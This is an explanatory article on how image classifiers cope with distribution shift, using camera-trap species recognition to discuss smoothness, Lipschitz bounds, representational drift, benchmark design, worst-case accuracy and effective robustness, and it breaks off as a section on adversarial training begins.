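# Training neural classifiers to withstand distribution shift, and whether smoothness conflicts with stable representations

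## Distribution shift, smoothness and stable representations

An image classifier assigns each picture a label from a fixed list. Developers train it on labelled examples and then measure its clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures from the same source that it labels correctly. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data people use it on, and it often lowers accuracy.

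One family of remedies for distribution shift makes the classifier smooth, meaning that a small change in the image should cause only a small change in the output or in the internal features that determine it. Related research tries to keep those internal features stable over time. A classifier can achieve either aim without the other, even though the two sound alike.

### A camera in the woods

Ecologists leave a camera trap at a fixed spot to photograph passing animals, and a classifier then sorts the pictures by species. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) describes an earlier test on 47,279 pictures from Canadian parks, in which the best of six networks was right on 95.6% of pictures from its training locations and 68.7% of pictures from new ones. The background is a likely cause. A fixed camera photographs the same clearing repeatedly, so a network can learn to use the clearing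 as evidence for deer. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar drop on pictures from 323 cameras. Macro F1, which weights every species equally, fell from 47.0 on familiar cameras to 31.0 on new ones.

Those networks are old, but accuracy also varies widely between sites for BioCLIP 2, a recent model that covers more than 800,000 species. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran it on 546 camera traps without any training on those sites. It exceeded 90% accuracy at 161 sites and scored between 50% and 80% at another 162. Not all of that spread is due to distribution shift, since some sites are harder than others. At 214 of the 546 sites, plain fine-tuning (further training) on labelled pictures from every period at the site still did worse than no fine-tuning. Jeon and colleagues attribute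 this largely to species with very few pictures.

How a picture is taken also affects accuracy, even when the subject stays the same. Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, printed 20 pictures and photographed the prints under five light levels. With automatic exposure, average accuracy over 12 model configurations was 53.9% for small prints and a short lens, and 87.6% for large prints with the lens zoomed in. Exposure alone had as large an effect. In the small-print set-up, a random manual setting gave 31.2%, while the best setting for each picture and model, chosen in hindsight, gave 79.2%. Twenty pictures is a small sample, but accuracy also fell in *SNAP* (2025), a larger test of capture conditions, where only two classifiers came close to their usual accuracy and the others lost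 between 10 and 50%.

### Encoder and final layer

The classifier has two parts, an encoder and a final layer. The encoder $h$ turns a picture $x$ into a feature vector $h(x)$, its representation. The final layer has one weight vector $w_c$ for each class $c$, computes the score $w_c \cdot h(x)$, and picks the class with the highest score. In the camera-trap study, the encoder is BioCLIP 2's image network, and each $w_c$ comes from running the species' common name through the matching text network.

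It is useful to separate the representation from the final layer because either can fail without the other. A new camera may change the representation of a fox a lot without changing the predicted class from fox to badger. It may also change the representation only slightly, but in the direction that most affects the final layer's output, which can be enough to change the prediction.

### Four ways for the data to change

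The joint distribution $p(x,y)$ of images and labels can be factored as $p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$, the distribution of images times that of labels given an image, or as $p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$, the class frequencies times the distribution of images within each class. The usual kinds of shift, which *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) sets out, differ in which factor changes.

| Kind | What changes | What stays | At the camera site |
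|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | the inputs, $p(x)$ | the labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$ | night pictures after training on daytime ones |
| Label shift | class frequencies, $p(y)$ | the look of each class, $p(x \mid y)$ | the deer migrate and foxes fill half the pictures |
| Concept shift | the labelling rule, $p(y \mid x)$ | the inputs, $p(x)$ | the project splits "squirrel" into red and grey |
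| Subpopulation shift | the mix of subgroups | the data within each subgroup | more pictures from snow, fewer from grass |

Smoothness is best suited to covariate shift. If the new camera produces a picture close to one the classifier already labels correctly, and both have the same correct label, then a classifier whose output changes little over short distances will probably get the new one right.

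How much smoothness helps under distribution shift depends on how close the shifted inputs are to the training inputs. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 1/255, a step too small to see, moves the picture a Euclidean distance of about 1.5. Lowering every number by 0.2, as dusk might, moves it about 78. The picture shows the same animal after either change, but the second change is about fifty times as large, and smoothness over the short distance guarantees nothing over the long one. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates covariate shift with a classifier that trains on photographs of cats and dogs and then receives cartoons. The labelling rule is the same for both, but no small change of pixels turns a photograph into a cartoon.

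Label shift changes how often each class appears. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of deer and 60% of foxes. Its accuracy is 91.5% with nine deer to every fox, but 77.5% with equal numbers. The individual pictures are unchanged, so there is no change of input for smoothness to dampen. The appropriate fix is to adjust the scores for the new frequencies, for instance by adding a constant to the scores of rare species, as Jeon and colleagues try.

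Smoothness cannot correct for concept shift, in which the right label for a given input changes. A classifier is a function of the picture, so it always gives the same picture the same label. If the right label changes, someone has to collect new labels, because the classifier's behaviour on neighbouring pictures cannot supply them. If anything, smoothness spreads the outdated label to those neighbours. In the extreme case, the labels of a two-class task are swapped, and the best classifier for the old task becomes the worst possible one for the new task, even though the inputs look the same. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) concludes more generally that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between input and label.

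In subpopulation shift, the proportions of different groups in the data change between training and use. Koh and colleagues write the data as a weighted mixture $\sum_d q_d P_d$, where $P_d$ is the distribution for camera, region or group $d$, and the weights $q_d$ can change. A new camera is a component whose training weight was zero. If a classifier relies on snow to recognise foxes, it will miss more of them when a larger share of the pictures show grass. Whether smoothness helps depends on which features it makes the classifier less sensitive to. Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, show in a simplified mathematical model, and on synthetic data built to match it, that training on inputs altered to mislead a classifier can either weaken or strengthen its reliance on incidental features such as snow. Saliency maps, which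 score each pixel by its influence on the decision, are one way to look for that reliance.

Real sites mix these kinds of shift. Jeon and colleagues measure the change in class frequencies by summing how much each species' share of the pictures changes from one interval to the next. The sum averages 0.77 at one of their cameras and 0.12 at another. Half the sum is the share of pictures that would have to change species to turn one interval's mix into the next, which is about 39% at the first camera and 6% at the second. Vegetation, light and weather change the backgrounds at the same time.

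### Measuring smoothness

The standard measure is the Lipschitz constant. As Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define it, a function $f$ is $K$-Lipschitz if

$$\|f(u)-f(v)\| \le K\,\|u-v\| \quad \text{for all inputs } u, v,$$

and the Lipschitz constant is the smallest such $K$. It caps how far the output can move per unit of movement in the input. The Jacobian $J_f(x)$ is the matrix of derivatives at $x$, with one row for each output and one column for each input coordinate. Its norm, in the sense of the greatest factor by which it stretches any direction, is the local version of the same quantity, and on a domain without gaps or dents (a convex one) the Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm found anywhere.

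Take a toy picture with two numbers, the brightness of the background $x_1$ and the redness of the fur $x_2$, and the linear encoder

$$h(x) = (3x_1,\; x_2), \qquad J_h = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Raising brightness by 0.1 moves the representation by 0.3, while raising redness by the same amount moves it by only 0.1. No direction moves the representation more per unit of change than brightness does, so the Lipschitz constant is 3.

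A final layer with the single weight vector $w = (0, 1)$ gives "red squirrel" the score $w \cdot h(x) = x_2$. This score does not depend on brightness, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, so the classifier's output is fairly smooth even though its representation changes sharply with brightness. Luo and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of a composed function is at most the product of the constants of its parts. Here that bound is $3 \times 1 = 3$, while the true value is 1. A smooth encoder followed by a final layer with a small Lipschitz constant therefore guarantees a smooth output, but as this example shows, the output can be smooth even when the encoder is not.

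Simple rescaling can also make a representation appear smoother. Dividing the encoder's output by 100 and multiplying $w$ by 100 reduces the encoder's Lipschitz constant from 3 to 0.03 but leaves every score, and so every decision, unchanged. A claim that a training method smooths the representation therefore means little unless we also know how the method changed the scale of the features.

For a given lead in score, a smaller Lipschitz constant guarantees that the decision stays the same under larger changes to the picture. Let $m$ be the winning class's lead over the runner-up, and let $K$ be the largest Lipschitz constant of the winner's lead over any rival class in a neighbourhood of the picture. Then no change shorter than $m/K$ within that neighbourhood can alter the decision. With a lead of 2 and a constant of 5, the decision is safe up to a distance of 0.4. Smoothness is not enough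 by itself, because a classifier that gives every class the same score on every picture has a constant of 0 but no lead.

The constant is restricted to a neighbourhood because a constant for the whole input space must also cover regions where no photograph ever falls. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) notes that the resulting global bound is usually too loose to be informative, while the exact local constant is intractable to compute. In practice researchers use estimates and upper bounds, which are still informative. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025) compares an ordinary network with one trained with a penalty on large output derivatives, and finds that the local bounds it computes correspond to how often each network fails when an attacker may alter the input within the same radius. From here on, "local smoothness" means smoothness near actual inputs, of the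 output or the representation as stated. Adversarial training and sensitivity penalties both target it directly. Adversarial training fits the network to inputs altered within a limit to raise the loss. Sensitivity penalties raise the loss when the output or representation changes in response to a small change in the input.

Slope is not the whole story, because slope can change from place to place. Curvature is the rate at which it does so. The function $10x$ is steep everywhere and has no curvature. The function $50x^2$ is perfectly flat at $x=0$, yet at $x=0.2$ it has already climbed to 2. If the Jacobian changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, then

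$$\|f(x+\delta)-f(x)\| \le \|J_f(x)\|\,\|\delta\| + \tfrac{1}{2}M\|\delta\|^2,$$

and for $50x^2$ at zero, where $M = 100$, the second term is everything: $\tfrac12 \cdot 100 \cdot 0.04 = 2$. A training method that flattens the slope at the training pictures alone can leave the classifier free to climb just beyond them.

### Two settings of stability

Representational stability means that representations change little over time. There are two quite different reasons why they might change.

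In one setting, the weights stay fixed while the inputs change. The ecologists install the classifier in spring, and then the leaves come out, the light changes and dust settles on the lens. If $X_t$ is the input at time $t$, the chain rule gives the rate of change of the representation as $J_h(X_t)\,\dot X_t$, the Jacobian times the velocity of the input. Landers (2026), in *Jacobian-Velocity Bounds for Deployment Risk Under Covariate Drift*, analyzes frozen classifiers using the same product for the output scores. Even fast drift is harmless in directions where the scores are flat, but slow drift can add up where they are steep. He also isolates a part of the change in loss that flattening does not control in general. The inputs may drift into regions where the label probabilities are different, and a score that stays the same can be wrong there.

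In the other setting, the inputs stay fixed and the weights change. Each winter the ecologists retrain the network on the year's new labels, then run the old pictures through it again and compare the new vectors with the previous ones. Representational drift is the change in the representation of the same inputs as the weights change. *Learning continually with representational drift* (van der Veldt, van de Ven and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for changes that leave performance intact, and counts the rest as learning or forgetting. Here the term includes changes that affect performance, because whether drift does harm is one of the questions to answer.

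The toy encoder shows how far apart the settings are. Suppose that background brightness rises from 0 to 2 over the summer.

Classifier A's representations are stable when its inputs change but not when it is retrained. Its encoder is $(0.1x_1,\; x_2)$. Over the summer, its representations move by only 0.2. In winter, a retraining run happens to swap the two features, giving $(x_2,\; 0.1x_1)$, and swaps the final layer's weights to match. Every score stays the same, and so does the Lipschitz constant, but the representation of the picture $(1,1)$ moves from $(0.1, 1)$ to $(1, 0.1)$, a distance of about 1.27.

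Classifier B has the encoder $(3x_1,\; x_2)$, and its owners retrain only the final layer, so the representation of any old picture stays the same. The summer shift, however, moves representations by 6.

A's instability is not a problem if the whole classifier is deployed as a unit, but it becomes one if something still depends on the old vectors, such as a stored index of past pictures or a final layer that nobody updated. Applying the old weights $(0,1)$ to the new encoder's output would give the score $0.1x_1$, so the classifier would sort squirrels by the brightness of the background.

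The example follows from the algebra of a linear encoder $h(x)=Wx$. A change of input $\delta$ moves the representation by $W\delta$, while a change of weights $\Delta W$ moves it by $\Delta W\,x$. Smoothness training shrinks all or part of $W$, which appears in the first expression but not the second.

Both settings arise at the same site, and neither leaving the network unchanged nor updating it is safe by default. Jeon and colleagues found that, on 20 of their cameras, plain fine-tuning on all past pictures cut average accuracy on the next interval from 75.8% to 53.2%, while a more careful recipe raised it to 82.2%. On eight long-running cameras, a model frozen after a quarter of the intervals averaged 73.1% on later ones, and a model frozen after three quarters averaged 82.7%, although the later freeze left fewer intervals to test on.

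### Does smoothness help or hinder?

The central question is whether training for smoothness helps or hinders each kind of stability. With fixed weights, it should help, because a smaller Jacobian means that the same seasonal change in the pictures changes the representation less. But the season may change pictures along a direction that also separates the species, and making the representation less sensitive along that direction would discard information that distinguishes them.

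When the weights change, the algebra suggests no reason to expect smoothness to keep representations stable, so the evidence has to come from experiments. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) reports less forgetting with a method that includes local smoothing, but the method has two other components, and forgetting is a loss of accuracy rather than a movement of features. Kazanskii (2026), in *Geometry of Forgetting*, does find that performance tends to suffer on the images whose representations move most during later training. An anchor penalty can hold features in place more directly by penalizing the network for moving its representations away from those of an earlier version. Si and Qin (2026), in *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, found that this kind of anchoring suppressed drift but made later tasks harder to learn.

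## Choosing the shifts and measuring worst-case accuracy

Testing whether a smoother classifier is more robust to distribution shift requires choosing which shifts to test and how to combine the scores. Either choice can change which of two classifiers scores higher. A workable procedure is to list the shifts likely to occur in use, find or build a test set for each, fix each shift's severity, keep some shifts out of all tuning, and report clean, mean and worst-case accuracy.

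### From a list of shifts to test sets

The list of shifts should come from the conditions in which the classifier will be used. For the ecologists' camera traps, it might include new locations, night, snow, a dirty lens and a new camera model, as well as combinations that occur in practice, such as a new location at night. Almost any list should include a change in a misleading cue, such as foxes on grass when the training set mostly showed foxes on snow. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) found that misleading cues were harder for classifiers than the other shifts it tested, even when several of those were combined.

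Each shift then needs labelled pictures. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) calls a shift natural if its test pictures are unaltered, and synthetic if it was made by altering existing pictures. Synthetic shifts are easy to make, and an altered picture keeps its old label. But they include only the changes their programmer thought of. For example, a fog filter whitens the picture, while real fog may also change which animals come out and how close they stand to the camera.

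Researchers who study general-purpose classifiers mostly use existing test sets built around ImageNet, a photo collection whose standard test set has 50,000 images in 1,000 categories.

| Test set | Contents |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs, gathered by much the same procedure as the originals |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches and line drawings |
| ImageNet-R | art, cartoons, sculptures and other renditions |
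| ImageNet-A | unaltered photographs that standard classifiers find hard |
| ImageNet-C | the original test photographs with synthetic noise, blur, weather or digital artefacts, at five severities |

Recent studies still use these sets. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, and reports results on all five. For ImageNet-C, it uses 15 types of corruption at the highest severity. *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses the first four sets to test networks on 100 ImageNet categories. ImageNet-A covers only 15 of those categories and ImageNet-R only 19, so the study compares each shifted score with clean accuracy on the same categories. Otherwise, the effect of having easier or harder categories would be mistaken for an effect of the shift.

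Whether a test set contains a shift depends on what the classifier trained on. Blur and JPEG artefacts are new to a network trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, but not to one trained on pictures from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION, a huge collection of captioned web pictures, and easily found pictures that resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. They then designed six distortions odd enough to be rare online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from the new set. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) suggests that CLIP's high scores on older benchmarks of photographs, paintings and cartoons may partly reflect test material in its training data.

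ImageNet-A consists of photographs that one particular network, ResNet-50, had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks with lower clean accuracy than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while among networks with higher clean accuracy, each extra point of clean accuracy brought at least eight points on ImageNet-A. A low score on ImageNet-A therefore depends a good deal on how the photographs were chosen, and it poorly predicts a classifier's accuracy on photographs not chosen for difficulty.

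Ecologists would have to build most of their own test sets, and field tests are expensive. *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied which pictures to test first. The researchers took pictures that a classifier labelled correctly, applied nine synthetic corruptions at two severities, and ranked the pictures by the average probability the classifier still gave the right label. The 20% with the lowest averages contained 67% of the failures when a camera photographed the pictures on a screen under mild conditions, and 45% of the failures with printed pictures. Ranking by the classifier's confidence on the clean pictures found 58% and 36% respectively, and a random fifth would find about 20%. These results, averaged over 44 classifiers, make a good case for using synthetic corruptions to look for failures. The riskiest fifth cannot also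 be used to estimate accuracy, because its pictures were selected as the most likely to fail.

### Fixing the severity

Accuracy at one severity of shift is a poor guide to accuracy at the next. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle than We Think*, added noise to handwritten digits in ten equal steps. They trained small networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness to shift. The networks that did best at the fourth noise level lost more than ten points of accuracy on average at the fifth. With ordinary training alone, the networks that did best at the fourth level scored 77.8% at that level, 47.7% at the fifth and 26.5% at the sixth.

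A good result under a strong shift does not guarantee a good result under a mild one. Adding very noisy digits to the training data improved accuracy at all the milder noise levels, but adding strongly rotated digits did not reliably improve accuracy on slightly rotated ones and sometimes reduced it. In the same paper, CLIP was surprisingly weak on noisy digits. With a new final layer fitted to clean digits, it did about as well on clean digits as a network trained from scratch, but at the mildest noise level its accuracy dropped over 40 points more than the other network's. CLIP was trained on images from the web, where noisy digits are presumably rare. This again suggests that exposure to a particular shift matters more than a general ability to withstand shifts.

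Classifier rankings also change on realistic pictures, not just on toy problems like digits. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to gradually add snow, fog, a painted style and 11 other changes, and tested more than 40 classifiers at five severities. On the painted pictures, a standard vision transformer did better than its rivals at a low severity and worse at high ones, a reversal that an average over severities would hide.

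Dünkel and colleagues also record each picture's failure point, the lowest severity at which the classifier gets it wrong. With snow, failures accumulated gradually as severity increased. With the cartoon style, most occurred at around the same severity, possibly because the classifiers began to answer "comic book", which is an ImageNet category. A user study found that about 1% of the generated pictures did not show the right class, but the advice to report accuracy at each severity applies to pictures from any source.

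The severities should match conditions at the site. Taking the lowest score across all levels up to the maximum can make the result useless. Li, Klein and colleagues set the strongest level of each distortion so that either people or a reference network would do no better than chance. The lowest score would then be close to chance for many classifiers and would hardly distinguish them. Wei and colleagues keep such conditions separate by grouping conditions according to the average accuracy of all the classifiers on a development set. They call a condition mild if this accuracy is at least 40%, severe if it is 20% to 40%, and extreme if it is lower. The report of results should include these cut-offs, because the average classifier may get more than half the pictures wrong in a "mild" condition.

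### Keeping some shifts out of tuning

A classifier can learn a particular distortion without becoming better at handling others. Li, Klein and colleagues fine-tuned a large network on distorted training pictures to check that their distortions left enough information for recognition. Its accuracy rose from 24.6% to 67.4% on pictures covered with stickers, and from 51.2% to 93.6% on pictures cut into bent vertical lines. Accuracy on undistorted pictures barely changed. They take these gains to show that the task is solvable, not that the network became more robust in general, and ask others not to train on the distortions.

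The same problem arises, less obviously, when developers use test results to make choices. If they try ten strengths of a sensitivity penalty and keep the one that scores best on snow, the snow score no longer estimates performance on an unfamiliar shift, even though the training set contained no snowy pictures. The ecologists could tune on night pictures and dirty lenses, and save snow and the new camera for a single final test. It is best to hold back whole shifts as well as individual pictures, because if the developers had tuned on snow, new snowy pictures would still test a condition they had tuned for.

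The DomainBed benchmark tested 14 methods for handling unfamiliar kinds of data, using one protocol on seven image datasets. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recounts that the gains papers had reported before DomainBed turned out to come largely from inconsistent evaluation.

### Mean and worst accuracy

Suppose the ecologists test two classifiers on three shifts.

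| | New location | Night | Snow | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | 84% | 51% | 74.3% | 51% |
| Model B | 78% | 75% | 66% | 73.0% | 66% |

Model A has the higher mean and Model B the higher worst-case shifted accuracy, so the choice between them depends on how many of the pictures show snow. If a share $q$ of the pictures shows snow and the other two conditions split the rest equally, Model A's overall accuracy is $86(1-q) + 51q$ and Model B's is $76.5(1-q) + 66q$. Model A is more accurate overall when $q$ is below about 0.39, and Model B when it is above. With snow in a tenth of the pictures, Model A is right 82.5% of the time and Model B about 75.5%, so picking Model B for its better worst case would lower overall accuracy by about seven points.

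The worst score is most useful when nobody knows how often each condition will occur. Accuracy on any mix of the three conditions is a weighted average of the three scores, so it cannot fall below the lowest. Model B is therefore right at least 66% of the time on any mix, as long as the pictures within each condition stay the same. This guarantee does not cover conditions missing from the list. Adding a condition can lower the worst score but never raise it, so the score means little without the list of conditions. If the ecologists added pictures taken in total darkness, both models might score 10%, and the worst score would no longer distinguish them.

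Clean accuracy is needed alongside the other two figures because a classifier that labels every picture a deer can show no drop in accuracy under shift. Carvalho, Jiménez Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning*, argue that such a classifier is robust by definition and that accuracy mixes robustness with skill at the task. They propose a label-free measure of how closely a model's predicted probabilities agree between original and shifted data. It could help diagnose instability, but an ecologist would still need to measure accuracy because consistent predictions can be wrong.

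### Four meanings of "worst"

Papers use "worst case" for several quantities, which can differ widely for the same classifier.

| Worst over | Calculation | At the camera site |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts | find the accuracy on each shifted test set and take the lowest | snow, at 51% |
| Subgroups | find the accuracy on each class or group in one test set and take the lowest | foxes, at 60% |
| Near-identical versions | count a picture as correct only if the classifier gets every version right, then average | neighbouring frames of one deer |
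| Attacks | count a picture as correct only if no allowed alteration makes the classifier fail, then average | changes of up to 1/255 per pixel value |

A classifier can do badly on a subgroup even when the test set contains no shift. Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues therefore argue in *Classifiers Should Do Well Even on Their Worst Classes* that a single accuracy figure is not enough, even on a fixed test set. For example, two fake-news detectors in *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) had almost the same average accuracy, 91.58% and 91.63%, but scored 86.96% and 89.66% on their weakest topics. Another detector averaged 88.65%, with 97.37% on military news and 75.00% on science.

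For near-identical versions of the same example, worst-case accuracy takes the minimum over each example's versions, then averages over examples. The order of these steps can greatly change the score. Suppose a classifier sees ten video frames of each of 100 animals and misses a different ten animals in each frame position. Its accuracy is 90% at every position, so its worst position also scores 90%. But it misses every animal once, so its accuracy is zero if an animal counts as correct only when all ten frames are right. An ecologist who took a majority vote over each animal's frames would get all 100 animals right, whereas a driver-assistance system that brakes on a single frame might fail every time.

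Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, applied this strict count to real video. They chose one frame from each of 3,139 videos and collected up to ten frames on either side, a span of about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators then threw out frames that looked different from the chosen one or had the wrong label. For each video, the score is

$$\min_{b \in N(a)} \mathbf{1}[f(b) = y],$$

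where $a$ is the chosen frame, $N(a)$ the set of similar frames, and $y$ the correct label. Across 45 classifiers, accuracy fell from the chosen frame to the worst frame by a median of 16 points on one dataset and 10 on the other. The review of frames had a modest effect: for a representative classifier, it reduced the drop by 1.8 points and 1.1 points.

If $N(a)$ instead contains every image within a set distance of $a$, the average of the same expression is accuracy under attack. Nobody can check all those images, so evaluators search for one that the classifier gets wrong, and a weak search overestimates accuracy. The video test needs no search. It also comes close to testing whether the output is locally smooth, since the changes from frame to frame look small, though they may not be small in pixel values.

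Smoothness training gave a mixed result on the YouTube videos. An ordinary ResNet-50 fell from 57.0% accuracy on the chosen frames to 43.8% on the worst, a drop of 13.2 points. A larger network with adversarial training fell from 53.6% to 43.2%, a smaller drop of 10.4 points, but it was no more accurate on the worst frames. Further training of an ordinary ResNet-50 on video frames improved accuracy far more, to 91.4% on the chosen frames and 82.0% on the worst. On the other dataset, the same further training raised both scores but left the drop at 15 points.

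Comparing each original picture with its altered version also shows changes that can't be seen from the two accuracies alone. Wei and colleagues write the fall in accuracy as the share of pictures that go from right to wrong minus the share that go from wrong to right. If 10% go from right to wrong and 8% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by only two points, although the shift has changed the outcome for 18% of the pictures.

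### The lowest of many noisy scores

The minimum over a list of measured accuracies is usually lower than the true minimum, because it tends to pick out the test set with the worst luck. Suppose a classifier is right on exactly 70% of all possible pictures under each of twenty shifts, and each test set contains 500 of them. The standard error of one score, in percentage points, is

$$100\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 2.05.$$

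The lowest of twenty independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations below the mean. The expected lowest score is therefore about $70 - 1.87 \times 2.05 \approx 66.2\%$, even though the classifier is equally accurate on every shift.

With five shifts instead of twenty, the expected minimum is 67.6%, so a team that tests fewer shifts gets a higher worst-case score for the same classifier. Scores from small test sets vary most, so they are the minimum more often than they should be. Twenty corruptions of the same 500 photographs share some of their sampling error, which reduces the downward bias in the minimum. But an unlucky choice of photographs then lowers all twenty scores.

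The simplest way to reduce the bias is to use larger samples, though few ecologists have thousands of labelled pictures for a shift such as foxes in snow. With 5,000 pictures per shift, the expected minimum in the example is 68.8%, and about 7,300 pictures reduce the bias to one point. Li, Klein and colleagues used 4,368 pictures for each distortion at each intensity. They chose this size so that a three-point difference between models would be statistically significant.

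Confidence intervals show how much of a low score could be due to chance, but they need to be wider when there are more shifts. In the example, an ordinary 95% interval around the lowest score would lie entirely below the true 70% in about 40% of repetitions. A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error by the number of shifts, twenty, which gives each shift a 99.75% interval. Around a measured 66%, that interval runs from roughly 60% to 72% and includes the true value. Shankar and colleagues use 95% intervals for individual scores, and Taori and colleagues use 99.5% intervals. With twenty shifts, 99.5% intervals would all contain their true accuracies at least 90% of the time.

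A second test set can also remove the bias. The ecologists use the first set only to find the shift with the lowest score, then collect new pictures under that shift and report the accuracy on those. The chance errors that lowered the first score don't carry over to the new pictures, so in the example the expected second score is 70%. When the shifts really differ, the reported accuracy can be too high, because the first round may not pick the true worst shift. Retesting the three or four shifts with the lowest scores reduces this risk.

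With 500 pictures in each test set, Model B's 15-point lead in snow is almost five standard errors, far too large to attribute to chance. A four-point lead between models at around 70% accuracy would be less than one and a half standard errors if each model had its own test pictures. The comparison can be more precise when both models label the same 500 pictures. If only the first model is right on 40 of them and only the second is right on 20, the lead is still four points, but its standard error falls to about 1.5 points because the pictures that both get right or both get wrong no longer add noise.

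### Allowing for clean accuracy

Classifiers with high clean accuracy generally do well on shifted data too. A new training method can therefore raise accuracy on shifted data just by raising clean accuracy. In 2020, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions to separate this effect from gains specific to shifted data.

They plotted shifted accuracy against clean accuracy for models with no special robustness training. On a log-odds scale, $\operatorname{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$, the points lay close to a straight line for several natural shifts, and almost exactly on one for ImageNet-V2. The line gives a predicted shifted accuracy $\beta(x)$ for any clean accuracy $x$:

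$$\operatorname{logit}\beta(x) = w\operatorname{logit}(x) + b.$$

Effective robustness is the amount by which a model beats that prediction,

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)).$$

Suppose a shift halves the odds of a correct answer, so that $w = 1$ and $b = -\ln 2$. A model with 80% clean accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, and the line predicts odds of 2 to 1, or 66.7%. If the model scores 75% under the shift, its effective robustness is 8.3 points. For a model with 90% clean accuracy, the line predicts 81.8%, so a score of 76% gives an effective robustness of −5.8 points, even though this model is more accurate under the shift than the first.

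*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* uses "effective robustness" for a different quantity, shifted accuracy divided by clean accuracy. The two measures can give different results. Under the shift that halves the odds, models with clean accuracies of 75% and 90% should score 60% and 81.8%. If they do, both have zero effective robustness in the original sense, but their ratios are 0.80 and 0.91. The ratio is higher for the more accurate model, even though the line already predicts that difference from clean accuracy.

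A method can also gain effective robustness by losing clean accuracy, since that lowers the shifted accuracy it is predicted to have. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy when a method is applied to a given model. A useful method should improve both, but few did on natural shifts, and none improved both by a large margin.

Results from adversarial training show why both effective and relative robustness are necessary. On the two sets of video frames from Shankar and colleagues, adversarially trained models averaged 6.7 and 4.9 points of effective robustness, but the ResNet-50 models among them averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points of relative robustness. On average, these ResNet-50 models were more accurate on the shifted frames than their low clean accuracy predicted, but less accurate than the ordinary networks. On ImageNet-R, however, one adversarially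 trained network had 22.7 points of effective robustness and gained 5.7 points of shifted accuracy.

Training on larger and more varied data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but it didn't help reliably. On natural shifts between datasets, the best models trained this way had an effective robustness of one or two percentage points, and one network trained on 300 million images had slightly negative effective robustness. Synthetic tests were poor substitutes for natural ones. Among models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks.

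Those findings concern networks from 2020, most of them trained only on ImageNet. Later models like CLIP seemed to be exceptions, with shifted accuracies far above the line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) traced much of this apparent advantage to the choice of clean test set. ImageNet's test pictures match the training data of an ImageNet network, but they are already somewhat unfamiliar to a network trained on captioned web pictures. The web-trained network therefore scores low on them for its general ability, and the line predicts too low an accuracy under shift. When the researchers used test pictures from the web collection as the clean set, the ImageNet networks seemed more robust.

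They then predicted shifted accuracy from both clean tests at once. The average effective robustness of the networks trained on LAION fell from 5.96 points to zero. On ImageNet-R, the share of variation that the prediction explained rose from 22% to 98%. The apparent robustness of these models therefore came mostly from a mismatch between their training data and the clean test. Their high shifted accuracy is still real, and its source hardly matters to someone who only needs a classifier that works. But it isn't evidence that the training method makes a network less sensitive to shift. The correction requires knowing what data a model was trained on, which developers of commercial models often keep private.

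More recent work suggests that the training objective matters as well as the data. Dünkel and colleagues compared networks of the same design under their generated shifts. They scored each network by how much error the shifts added, relative to an old reference network, so lower is better. A network trained on ImageNet with labels scored 0.926, and one first trained with labels on a much larger collection scored 0.722. A network trained on ImageNet first without labels and then with them scored 0.636. The score subtracts each network's clean error but, unlike effective robustness, does not adjust for the tendency of more accurate networks to lose less accuracy under shift.

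## Adversarial training and what it does under shift

Adversarial training is the best-known way to make a classifier's output locally smooth. For each training picture, a search finds a small change that raises the loss, the number that measures how wrong the output is. The network then learns to give the changed picture its original label. Researchers developed the method to defend against deliberate attacks. It may not also help with new cameras, weather or backgrounds, given the mixed results that Taori and colleagues got on natural shifts.

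### The objective and the search

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

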